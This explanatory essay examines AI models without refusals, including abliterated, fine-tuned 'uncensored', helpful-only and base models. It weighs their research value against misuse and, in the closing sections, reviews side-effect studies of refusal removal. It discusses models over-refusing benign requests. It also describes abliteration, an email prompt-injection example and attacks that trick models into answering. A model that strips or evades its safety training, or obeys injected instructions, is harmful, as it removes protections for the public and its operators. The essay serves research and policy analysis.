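# AI models without refusals: their research value, their misuse, and how to release them responsibly

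## What models without refusals are and who wants them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, decline some requests. If someone asks how to make explosives from household items, for example, the model normally replies that it can't help. Researchers call it a refusal when a model does not do what the prompt asks, usually because it was trained to treat such requests as harmful. A model without refusals is any model that rarely or never declines, however it came to be that way. Many people call these models "uncensored".

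Some scientists want models without refusals for their work. Young (2025), who works in the neuroscience department of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, describes this need in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* ("abliteration" is a nickname for editing a finished model so that it stops refusing). He accepts that refusals protect the public, for instance by stopping models from helping with weapons or with manipulating people, but says they also impede cognitive modelling, adversarial testing and security analysis. How far he is right depends partly on where refusals come from.

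### How a model comes to refuse

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since many documents contain lists of questions.

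To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers collect sample prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Some of the prompts are harmful, and the sample answer to those is a refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training minimises the negative log probability the model assigns to each token of the sample answer, summed over the answer and averaged over all examples. This calculation treats refusals the same way as recipes or computer code, so the model learns to refuse as it learns everything else at this stage. The paper also cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that making about 5% of the training set refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the training mix for Olmo 3, a model with openly documented training data, has 2.1 million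 examples, of which one safety set makes up 10,957, or about 0.5%.

Most developers then train the model on preferences. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training favours the better one. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes "legions of workers" who teach commercial models when and how to refuse. Even so, some harmful requests get through, and users complain that the models refuse innocuous ones.

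A model's refusals therefore depend on what its developer put into the training data, which varies between developers. According to *TuCo* (2025), the developers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma included safety data, while Mistral and Vicuna were trained only to follow instructions. A company can thus release an assistant that refuses few requests without anyone having removed refusals from it.

Refusal also comes in degrees. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give the safe part of an answer, with cautions or alternatives, where they would once have declined outright. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a tester asking for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model worked on the scene but left out the script of the call, on the grounds that the script would work just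 as well outside the novel. A researcher who identifies refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count this response as an answer.

### Four kinds of model without refusals

A base model has no trained refusals because it was never trained to act as an assistant. It can still write a refusal if that is the most likely continuation of the text. It is also awkward to use, because the researcher has to phrase the task as a document for the model to continue.

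A helpful-only model has been through assistant training, but its own developer left out or reduced the part that teaches refusal. Developers normally keep these models in-house or share them with vetted testers, and use them mainly for measurement. Anthropic found that several of its biological-risk tests underestimated the model's abilities because it refused, so it took those scores from a helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused a small fraction of the tasks, and nearly all models described as "without refusals" still refuse some requests.

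People other than the developer make the other two kinds. They start from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, and they can remove the refusals cheaply. One of these kinds is the fine-tuned "uncensored" model, which loses its refusals through further training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, separates those built to answer every question from those built to be better at producing malicious content. The difference matters a lot to scientists, because the second sort has learned new material as well as losing its refusals.

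An abliterated model is one whose weights someone has edited directly, without retraining, to stop it from refusing. The edit does not always remove every refusal. Young's edited models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful prompts, though he counted refusals by keyword, so his counts include many replies that gave a warning and then answered. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which found 3,471 original uncensored models on the hosting site Hugging Face, reports that people also merge these models with others, so a model's name may not show which models it was made from.

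### Refusal, classifier and capability

A model's trained refusals, the external classifiers around it, and its capability can vary separately, though people often confuse them. An external classifier is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Capability is what the model can do when nothing restricts it.

Anthropic's September release shows how filters can change what users get without changing the model. The company sells one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users with some of those filters relaxed. On the public version, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic for cybersecurity content, and a second model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8,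 answers blocked requests. As a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, even though its weights are the strongest at such work that Anthropic has released.

A researcher who gets access to a model with its classifiers turned off still has a model that is trained to refuse. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 this way as a coding agent, giving it 61 malicious requests ten times each, and it refused 90.3% of the time. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic loosely describes the model as having "no safeguards", meaning none of the added ones.

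A model's capability is also separate from its willingness to help. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of a model run two simulated influence campaigns on social media, one to depress turnout for a candidate and one to inflame divisions within a country. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused both tasks, and scoring those refusals as zeros would have measured willingness rather than skill.

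A model that answers everything may still answer badly. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* covers tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, in which Meta's small Llama 3.1 model scored 97 out of 100 for safety and an abliterated copy scored about 3. The group says the score measures only whether a model supplied what the prompt requested, not whether anyone could carry out the advice. The drop from 97 to 3 therefore reflects fewer refusals, but doesn't show how dangerous the answers were, which is harder to determine.

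### The uses that researchers claim

Young proposes four legitimate uses for models without refusals: cognitive science, red-teaming, bias auditing and fiction. He gives each about a sentence. In his experiments, he counts refusals and scores the edited models on general benchmarks, but he doesn't test any of the four uses.

Cognitive modelling means building an explicit model of a mental process and checking whether it behaves as people do. Suppose a psychologist thinks that people retaliate when they believe a harm was deliberate and hold back when retaliating would leave them worse off. She writes an equation that turns perceived intent and expected loss into a probability of retaliating, fits it to the choices of volunteers who read short scenes, and tests its predictions on new scenes. A language model could stand in for the volunteers. The psychologist gives it the same scenes, asks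 it to answer as a particular person would, and compares the spread of its answers with the human one. If the language model refuses to answer for the nastier scenes, she lacks data where her theory makes its prediction. Young calls this problem "artificial refusal artifacts".

Researchers dispute whether language models can stand in for people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then diverged from people's, including the answers of Centaur, a model tuned on psychological responses. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) reports that models imitate a given scholar better when they have that scholar's research history, but human annotators still judged at least 89% of the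 outputs to be plain imitation or a failed attempt at the scholar's way of thinking. Removing refusals would fill the gaps in a psychologist's data, but it would not make the models better at simulating people.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means probing a system with the inputs or actions an attacker would use. In one attack that Anthropic describes, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, telling the AI assistant that reads it to forward private correspondence, and sees whether the assistant obeys. Testers need many such attacks, and Young argues that ordinary models refuse to write them. Some surely do, but the model that refused 90.3% of malicious requests in the coding test above also completed 98.4% of a matched set of permitted ones, which included scanning networks and testing websites for vulnerabilities. Much defensive work evidently counts as permitted, at least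 by Anthropic's definition.

Young argues that an auditor cannot study bias in how a model represents a sensitive topic if the model declines to discuss it. That seems right for someone studying the model's internals. For someone studying how a product treats the public, refusals are part of the finding, because a model that writes jokes about one party but declines to write them about the other is biased in what it refuses. Anthropic scores refusals as a separate measure for each model in its own political audit (2.1% of prompts for Mythos 5.1, against 5.1% for its predecessor), and it doesn't need a version without refusals to do this.

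Developers are already weakening one argument for models without refusals, that fiction writers need them. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google acknowledged that its previous generation "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests" and said that it had trained the new one to refuse less. Its staff found that the resulting lapses were concentrated in sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. Google was assessing its own model, but its account suggests that novelists now have less difficulty with ordinary models than they did.

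Scientists appear to be a small part of the visible demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use uncensored models, a count that would miss private work such as a psychologist's own script. General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of the projects, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. The rest included sexual role-play and storytelling. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. Other people want an assistant that runs at home and doesn't lecture them. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports on a popular YouTuber who released one but drew a line at harm to oneself or others. Some people object to refusals on principle. The developer of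 one program for removing them told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable.

### Who has to decide

The researcher is the first to decide whether a study needs a model without refusals and, if she makes one, what to do with it afterwards. Young published some of his edited models openly and offers those with restrictive licences to verified researchers on request.

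An ethics board may never see the project. In the United States, institutional review boards examine research on human subjects, and Young states that his study needed no approval because it involved no human subjects. Boards have to decide whether such work falls within their remit. By Young's reasoning, studies with simulated participants do not, even though a released model could put people outside the study at risk.

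Developers choose how much to train a model to refuse requests, whether to publish its weights, and whom to trust with a less restricted version. They can't undo publication, and afterwards they can't see what people ask the model. Hosts such as Hugging Face then decide which modified copies to list, restrict or take down, often without being able to tell whether a laboratory or a criminal is downloading them.

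Lawmakers have only begun to examine these models. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched NCITE demonstrate abliterated models, and Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee afterward called their availability frightening. Legislators have to decide whether the law should apply to the people who make these models, the sites that host them, or only those who use them to do harm. The developer of the refusal-removal program is already working to keep it available in case hosts take the models down.

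## Deciding whether a cognitive study needs one

Refusals do the least damage when they are spread evenly across an experiment's conditions. If a model declines one scene in twenty whatever the scene contains, the researcher can run a few more trials to replace the lost 5%. Selective refusal, in which a model refuses more often in some conditions than in others, is worse because it can bias the results. The psychologist from the previous section thinks people retaliate when they believe a harm was deliberate. Suppose her model answers every scene about an accident but refuses a third of the scenes about deliberate harm, mostly the cruellest ones. Her average for deliberate harm then comes mostly from milder scenes, so she will probably underestimate the effect of intent, and she won't be able to tell from the average alone.

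### An experiment with uneven refusals

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, came across selective refusal while testing whether language models that behave like human subjects in classic psychology experiments are only reproducing what was in their training data, which includes textbook accounts of the experiments and their results. Bose built a benchmark called PsyAgentBench to test this and released 41,904 trials from it.

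Each experiment varies three things. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine work. The material is either the textbook's or an invented equivalent, such as made-up commodities in place of general-knowledge questions. The model has either no persona or a one-sentence persona describing it as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony ("high agreeableness") or as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing ("low agreeableness"). Bose ran every combination with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. He ran the conformity experiment on three open-weight models, and the other experiments in the main results only on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

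The results differed so much between experiments that Bose dropped a plan to compute one overall score. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several confederates give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and real subjects go along with them about 37% of the time. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so 83.3% of the time when it was named. In some of those transcripts, the model gave the correct length and then deferred to the group. The two Llama models almost never conformed in either case. In the framing experiment, people choose a sure outcome about 50 percentage points more often when it is described as a gain than when it is described as a loss. For gpt-oss-120B, the gap was 2 points with the experiment unnamed and 62 points with it named.

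Naming the experiment made little or no difference in two others, on anchoring and the sunk-cost effect. In anchoring, people's estimates typically move about halfway towards an arbitrary number they have been shown. gpt-oss-120B ignored the number when it could recall the fact in question and more or less copied it when the quantity was invented, which may be sensible because the prompt contained no other information to base an estimate on. The model showed practically no sunk-cost effect, which is people's tendency to continue a bad project because of what they have already invested in it.

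Refusals were rare in those four experiments but became a problem in the fifth, the minimal-group task. In the human version, an experimenter splits people into groups by a trivial criterion, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and asks them to divide points between the groups. People give their own group more. The favouritism index measures this as the in-group's points minus the out-group's, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1, and the human average is about 0.35. gpt-oss-120B often declined to divide the points. The table gives its refusal rates, each based on 160 trials.

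| Groups | Experiment named in the prompt? | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented, by coin flip | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented, by coin flip | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Each persona, including the disagreeable one, removed most of the refusals. Naming the experiment made refusals more common for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and less common for the invented ones, perhaps because the name made it clear that a division between fictional groups was a harmless exercise. Bose almost missed all of this because the script that searched for refusal phrases looked for straight apostrophes. The refusals contained curly ones, so the script classified them as unreadable output.

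### How far the missing answers could move the result

A researcher can calculate how much the refusals could have distorted the average without knowing what the missing answers would have been. Let *r* be the share of trials the model refused and *m* the average index over the trials it answered. If every missing answer had been −1, the full average would be (1 − *r*)*m* − *r*. If every missing answer had been 1, it would be (1 − *r*)*m* + *r*. The true average lies between these two values, which are 2*r* apart.

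gpt-oss-120B refused 38 times in 160 when the prompt named the experiment, used the Klee and Kandinsky groups and gave no persona. Bose reports the index for this condition and the agreeable persona together as a range from 0.215 to 0.248, so 0.22 is a reasonable estimate. At that value, the 122 answers sum to about 27. Counting every refusal as −1 would give an index of −0.07 across all 160, and counting every refusal as +1 would give 0.41. The model might therefore favour its own group more strongly than people do, or slightly favour the other group.

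With the disagreeable persona, the model refused 3 times and its favouritism index was about 0.08. The same calculation puts the true average between 0.06 and 0.10. This lies entirely within the range without the persona, −0.07 to 0.41, so the answers alone can't establish that the persona reduced favouritism, even though the measured index fell from 0.22 to 0.08.

The comparison between the two personas holds up much better. With the agreeable one, the model refused 4 times in 160, and even the lowest index in the published range leaves a true average of at least 0.18. That is well above the 0.10 ceiling for the disagreeable persona. So the same experiment contains one comparison that refusals have ruined and another that they have barely touched, and a researcher can find out which is which on the back of an envelope. (Ordinary sampling error comes on top of these ranges.)

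For an index that runs from −1 to 1, researchers can quickly test whether missing answers could reverse a result. They multiply each condition's average by its share of trials answered, then take the difference between the two conditions. If that difference is smaller than the sum of the two refusal rates, a reversal is possible. Between no persona and the disagreeable persona, the difference is about 0.09 and the refusal rates add up to about 0.26, so the missing answers could reverse the result.

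A researcher may have grounds to rule out some of these worst cases. For the no-persona average to fall to 0.10, the 38 missing answers would have to favour the other group by an average of more than a quarter of the points, whereas people tend to favour their own group. If she assumes only that the missing answers would not have favoured the other group on average, the lower limit rises from −0.07 to about 0.17 and the difference between the conditions remains. She would have to defend that assumption, because a model that refuses because dividing points by group looks like discrimination might well give the other group extra if it had to answer.

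### What the missing answers can look like

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Silenced Biases* that researchers can't assume a model's answers to the questions it refuses would be much the same as its answers to the others. They wrote 4,800 questions that each ask a model to pick one of ten groups for a role. The roles are flattering ("a promotable employee"), damning ("a healthcare scammer") or neutral (a person who drinks water). They tested ten open-weight models on these questions, first as the developers released the models and then with refusals suppressed.

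For five of the models, the share of questions with a usable answer rose from 13–49% to 94–100%. Every model tested departed from an even split by more than chance would explain. Llama 3.1 8B picked "American" as the strong job candidate about 91% of the time, 810% more often than an even split among ten options would predict. It picked "Black" as the likely reoffender about 56% of the time. Qwen-14B disproportionately associated Muslims with terrorism.

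Suppressing refusals might have created some of these preferences, so Himelstein and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They ran an established bias test on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the suppression. The bias scores barely changed, but the refusal rate fell only from 73% to 69%, so this is limited evidence. More persuasive evidence came from a model that was still refusing. Its internal activity already distinguished the answers it would later prefer from the ones it would not.

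For someone auditing the model itself, this is a good argument for suppressing refusals, because many fairness tests score a refusal as a fair answer and a model can pass by refusing. It is less useful to the psychologist. She learns that refused questions can have very lopsided answers, so she can't fill her gaps with the average of the rest, but not whether those answers resemble people's, because the study compared them with an even split instead of a human sample. The format also limits any comparison with people, since someone asked which nationality is most likely to drink water would probably say the question is silly, and a test that accepts only a choice of group discards that response.

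### Behaviour that training narrows without any refusal

Assistant training also seems to alter the answers that models do give, which is harder to detect than refusals, which can be counted. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of language models as simulated people. It cites work by La Cava and Tagarelli in which several open-weight models became less varied after instruction and preference training, and converged on the same conventional behaviour. Other studies in the review describe agents that suppress partisan or hostile behaviour and settle into polite agreement, in both speech and action. A researcher who simulates a town meeting with such agents might see them reach a consensus that results more from the models' training than from how people behave at town meetings.

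Some of the sameness comes from pretraining, whose effects Taillandier and colleagues distinguish from those of assistant training. Pretraining text over-represents educated, urban, English-speaking people, and a model given a short persona such as "rural factory worker" tends to drift back towards that average. Removing refusals would not change this, because the tendency was there before the model learned to refuse.

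The most detailed evidence on unpleasant characters comes from fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told each model that it was an expert actor. Other language models scored how well each performance matched the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists. That should worry psychologists more than the low score for villains, because few of them study murderers, while nearly every study of how people bargain, compete or retaliate involves self-interest.

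The models also replaced manipulation with open hostility. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her hurl insults while the rival flew into a rage and threatened to send her back in pieces. In a study of coercive relationships, a model that made this substitution would produce plenty of hostility but not the manipulation the study needed.

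Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains, partly because the Claude models, which have a reputation for strictness, ranked low. But models from Alibaba and DeepSeek had the two worst scores, and a later DeepSeek model had the second-best, which complicates that explanation. Models may also have read less dialogue from villains, who made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection of fiction behind the test. The study didn't test the same model with and without its safety training, which would be the way to settle the question.

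Language models don't always err on the side of kindness, either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. People cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, while some models cooperated far more and the rest never did. In another game, players choose how much to contribute to a common pot, and people contribute less as the rounds go on. Ten of eleven language models did not reproduce this decline. A simple formula, in which a player contributes more when others do, did reproduce it, with contributions falling from 48% of the player's money to 7%. These failures had nothing to do with refusals, and a psychologist who already has an equation may wonder what a language model would add.

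### Whether removing refusals brings the behaviour back

A model without refusals may not help a cognitive study, because editing out refusals leaves the rest of the model's assistant training in place, including whatever made it polite, agreeable and bad at scheming. To test this directly, a study would have to use such a model to simulate aggression, extremism, crime or mental illness and compare the results with human data. Very few studies like this appear to exist. The closest ones concern rude behaviour online, and there seem to be none on extremism, crime or mental illness.

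Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, come nearest. They used an uncensored version of a small open-weight model to play 30 social media users, with personality profiles taken from real Reddit users, and measured how toxic the posts were. They compared the spread of toxicity under three prompts with the spread on Reddit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was 1.37 for the prompt that didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 for the one that explicitly allowed it, and 0.07 for the one that told the model to adjust its toxicity to the person it was playing.

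A model without refusals matched real users poorly until the researchers found an instruction that made the match close. They chose that instruction because it matched the Reddit data, so the close match can't also count as a test of the model. The links between personality and toxicity are a better test. Among real users, agreeable people wrote less toxic posts, with a correlation of −0.18. In the simulation it was −0.32. The correlations for conscientiousness (−0.11 among real users, −0.16 in the simulation) and neuroticism (0.04 and 0.07) also had the right sign but were too strong. About 7% of the simulated posts were not believable as social media content.

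Fidone and colleagues then tested ways of moderating the simulated users and found that personalised warnings worked better than a standard one. They acknowledge that someone still has to check whether real users respond to warnings as the simulated ones did. They didn't run the simulation on the ordinary version of the same model, so it isn't clear that they needed the uncensored one.

Tuck and Verma (2024), in *Unmasking the Imposters*, compared ordinary and uncensored versions of small models to study the detection of fake tweets. They tuned the models on real tweets, then had them rewrite some of the same tweets while keeping the emotion. The human tweets were more often toxic than those of most ordinary models. Some uncensored versions came close to the human level, while others stayed well below it. On one measure of word-pair variety, people scored 3.49, ordinary models 3.39 and uncensored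 models 3.44, so the uncensored versions closed about half of a small gap. The uncensored versions had also received different further training, so the missing refusals may not explain the improvement.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitated real social media users after reading samples of their posts. Nearly all the models were more toxic than the person they were imitating, and Google's Gemini models exceeded the overall human level. Removing refusals from a model that is already too toxic is unlikely to make it imitate people better. Matching the human level of toxicity may also not be enough to reproduce how toxic users interact. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are all language-model agents. Toxic agents tended to follow one another, but only about half as strongly as toxic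 people do on a human network (0.10 against 0.20 on a standard measure of clustering).

Some studies of aggression claim success on weaker evidence. Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, set up four agents to represent types of childhood aggression, such as lashing out when provoked and using aggression to get something. The agents' behavior differed consistently across repeated runs, and Fu concludes that they accurately reproduce the types. But each agent's settings came from the theory that describes the types, so consistent runs show that the agents follow their settings, and children might still behave differently.

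In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used simulated groups to examine a question that would be hard to study in people. They varied threats to the groups' material conditions separately from threats to their values, and found that material threats raised hostility directly, while threats to values raised it only when material threats were absent. This is a useful hypothesis about human conflict, but it needs testing on human groups before anyone treats it as a finding about them, because simulated people often exaggerated or flattened the behaviour in the studies above.

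### The order in which to decide

The researcher should first run a pilot with the ordinary model and count refusals separately for each condition. An overall rate of 5% could mean 5% in every condition or 20% in the one she cares about. The pilot can't be tiny, because even 160 trials with no refusals are compatible with a true rate of about 2%. She should also count refusals, unreadable outputs and breaks in character separately. She should read some of each herself to catch problems like the curly apostrophes, and because a model may answer but omit the part she needed without any indication.

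Taillandier and colleagues propose a score that multiplies three quantities: the share of prompts the model doesn't refuse, the share in which it stays in character, and how well the remaining answers fit the persona. They haven't yet tested it, and it measures fidelity to the persona, not to real people. The three quantities are still worth recording separately. The combined score is less useful here because a low score could come from refusals or from poor role-playing, and only refusals would be a reason to change the model's willingness to answer.

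Next she should compute the bounds. If her conclusion holds in the worst case, she can report the refusals and keep using the ordinary model. That would be enough for a study like the comparison between agreeable and disagreeable personas above. If the conclusion holds only under an assumption about the missing answers, she can state the assumption and let readers judge it. If it doesn't hold even then, the problem is worth more effort to solve.

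Rewording is the easiest thing to try. Naming the experiment halved the refusals for Bose's coin-flip groups, and a single instruction accounted for most of the drop in refusals in the Reddit simulation. But wording also changes the behaviour under study. Naming the experiment raised conformity from 0% to 83%, and Schröder and colleagues found that models handle small changes of wording differently from people. So she should use the new wording in every condition, including those where the model never refused, and check that answers to the unproblematic scenes stay the same. Prompts designed to trick a model into answering are a worse idea. Himelstein and colleagues ran one such attack twice on the same models and got visibly different patterns of bias, which suggests that the attack itself was adding bias.

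She could also try another ordinary model, since developers train their models to refuse different things. In the tests of group preferences, one model gave usable answers to 49% of questions and another to 13%. She would have to repeat the pilot, though, and the two models would differ in more than their refusals.

A persona cuts refusals more reliably, at least on the evidence of one model and one task, but it can overwhelm the effect being studied. Bose's disagreeable persona eliminated conformity and reversed the framing effect. In another experiment, on whether receiving a favour makes people more willing to return one, the agreeable persona complied 100% of the time and the disagreeable one almost never, whether or not there had been a favour, so the experiment measured only the persona. A bare name with no character traits might reduce refusals without this side effect, but nobody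 has tested it yet. If the study needs personas anyway, because it compares kinds of people, using them adds little further drawback. She should still avoid pushing them hard, since Taillandier and colleagues warn that strongly forced personas turn into stereotypes.

A base model hasn't had the assistant training that teaches refusal and narrows behaviour, so it is the one alternative that might help with both problems. It takes more work, because the psychologist has to recast each scene as, say, an interview transcript or a completed questionnaire, and discard continuations that go off topic. She also has to worry more that the model is repeating findings from textbooks. One Llama model with an agreeable persona conformed 46% of the time on Asch's original lines and 4% on invented material, which looks a lot like recall. A base model may be at least as prone to this, so she should write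 new scenes.

A model without refusals becomes a reasonable choice only after these attempts fail. It can fill the gaps in her data. Going by the studies so far, it probably won't make the answers she already had more human, and removing the refusals may have changed the model in other ways that she would have to check. She also needs human answers to at least some of the scenes that the ordinary model refused. Without them, she couldn't tell how accurate the new answers were, and these are the scenes where language models have the worst record. If she has them, she can test the model on those scenes first and use it on the rest only if it does well. She would still have to obtain such a model, or make one and decide who else may have it.

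## Checking that removing refusals changed nothing else

The psychologist can use an edited model to fill the gaps in her data only if the edit changed nothing but the refusals. If it also made the model more hopeful or more agreeable, the new answers wouldn't be comparable with the old ones, and she couldn't detect the problem from the new answers alone. She can check by giving the edited model and its original a task that neither refuses. Any difference between them must then be a side effect of the edit, or of something else that changed with it.

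### A task with nothing to refuse

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, ran a test like this on share prices. He operates a simulated investment fund in which language models analyse companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and argue for and against each share. Another model, acting as research director, then bets on whether the price will rise or fall. Fafuła reused the saved analyses and debates for 60 shares over 18 weeks and changed only the director. He tested Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and an abliterated copy of each. Each model made every decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The two original models made half of these and never refused.

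Weekly share price movements are close to random, and none of the models showed any skill at predicting them. A consistent difference between two models that read the same evidence therefore reflects a tendency to favor one direction. The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła registered the direction of this effect before collecting the data. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain it.

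After the edit, the models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The original Qwen chose the shortest time horizon, one week, about 95% of the time, while the edited copy did so about 55% of the time. Each director also had to admit a weakness in its own decision, and there both edited models used fewer words of doubt than the originals. Qwen's rate fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words. The result on words of doubt is weaker evidence because Fafuła settled the list of words only after the runs.

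One person made both edited models and has not fully published the procedure. The whole experiment was in Polish and used a single role. Fafuła also can't say whether the models became more optimistic about shares or just more positive about everything.

When a study uses the model to make claims about people, the extra optimism probably makes those claims less accurate. Sabat (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, found AI replies more bullish than human investors, and asking the model to respond as a professional investor closed only about 14% of the gap. If Fafuła's originals had the same lean, which he didn't measure, the edit moved them further from human investors. The originals are unlikely to have been neutral. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested how 16 models estimate probabilities and found a bias in every one, optimistic in fourteen and pessimistic in two. The original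 is still the right control, even if it is inaccurate, because it differs from the edited copy only in the edit.

Fafuła's results describe the edited copies, not the original models. Someone who measured only the edited Gemma and published the result as a finding about Google's Gemma would have overstated by about 12 percentage points how often Google's model bets on a rise.

A shift like this need not ruin an experiment. The psychologist is interested in the difference between two conditions, say deliberate harm and accidental harm. If the edit raises retaliation by 12 points in both, the difference stays the same. It goes wrong when the edit moves one condition more than the other. The distortion is

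(edited − original in condition A) − (edited − original in condition B).

In Fafuła's data, the edit raised Gemma's optimism by 13.8 points in rising weeks and 9.0 in falling weeks, and Qwen's by 5.9 and 10.3. A study of how market conditions affect optimism would therefore find an effect 4.8 points larger with the edited Gemma than with the original, and 4.4 points smaller with the edited Qwen. The data include only six falling weeks, and Fafuła gives no interval for these differences, so they may be noise. She still has to check them, because an overall average would hide them.

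### A bias that outlasted the refusals

Some people choose edited models because they expect them to be free of political censorship. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested this with questions about Taiwan, using NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and an abliterated copy of each. The models judged pairs of opposing statements, one matching the position of Taiwan's government and the other Beijing's. Each pair appeared in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. A program converted the characters one by one, so the two Chinese versions had the same content.

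Ko's score for a pair is the probability that the model answers yes to the Taiwanese statement minus the probability that it answers yes to Beijing's. It runs from −1 to 1. The table gives the averages for the 16 pairs about sovereignty.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
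| Qwen, edited | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

Switching from Traditional to Simplified characters changed the original Bolt's scores by 0.53, while removing its refusals changed them by at most 0.06. Removing refusals had a larger effect on Qwen, raising its scores by 0.21 to 0.34. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited copy refused none. The edited copy could also distinguish the statement that the army fired on civilians from its denial, which the original could not. But the gap between the scripts remained (0.35, compared with 0.29 before), and the edited Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability between 0.77 and 0.98 depending on the script.

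All four models scored at least 0.92 in every script on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so they weren't simply bad at reading Simplified Chinese. The bias more likely comes from the text that models learn from. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those that mentioned Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional characters. Ko couldn't inspect either model's training data, but if this explanation is right, there is no reason to expect that removing refusals would remove the bias.

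Bolt had a different side effect, which Ko calls acquiescence. It became more likely to agree with any statement. In Traditional Chinese, its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and on one phrasing its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would have reported a change of political opinion, but asking both and subtracting one probability from the other shows almost no such change.

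Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature, so readers may dispute which answers count as correct. This matters less when comparing an original model with its edited copy, since both are scored the same way. A bigger problem is that the edit may not explain Qwen's shift, because 89 of the 144 components that differed between the two files were also stored at higher numerical precision in the edited one.

A psychologist simulating Chinese-speaking readers could easily mistake the gap between results in traditional and simplified characters for a difference between Taiwanese and mainland opinion. The prompts didn't describe a reader, so the gap is evidence about the model and perhaps about text on the web. She would need to survey people to learn what they think. An auditor can conclude that the edited Qwen answers questions about 1989 that the original refused, but not that its answers are unbiased.

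### Whether careful removal avoids the side effects

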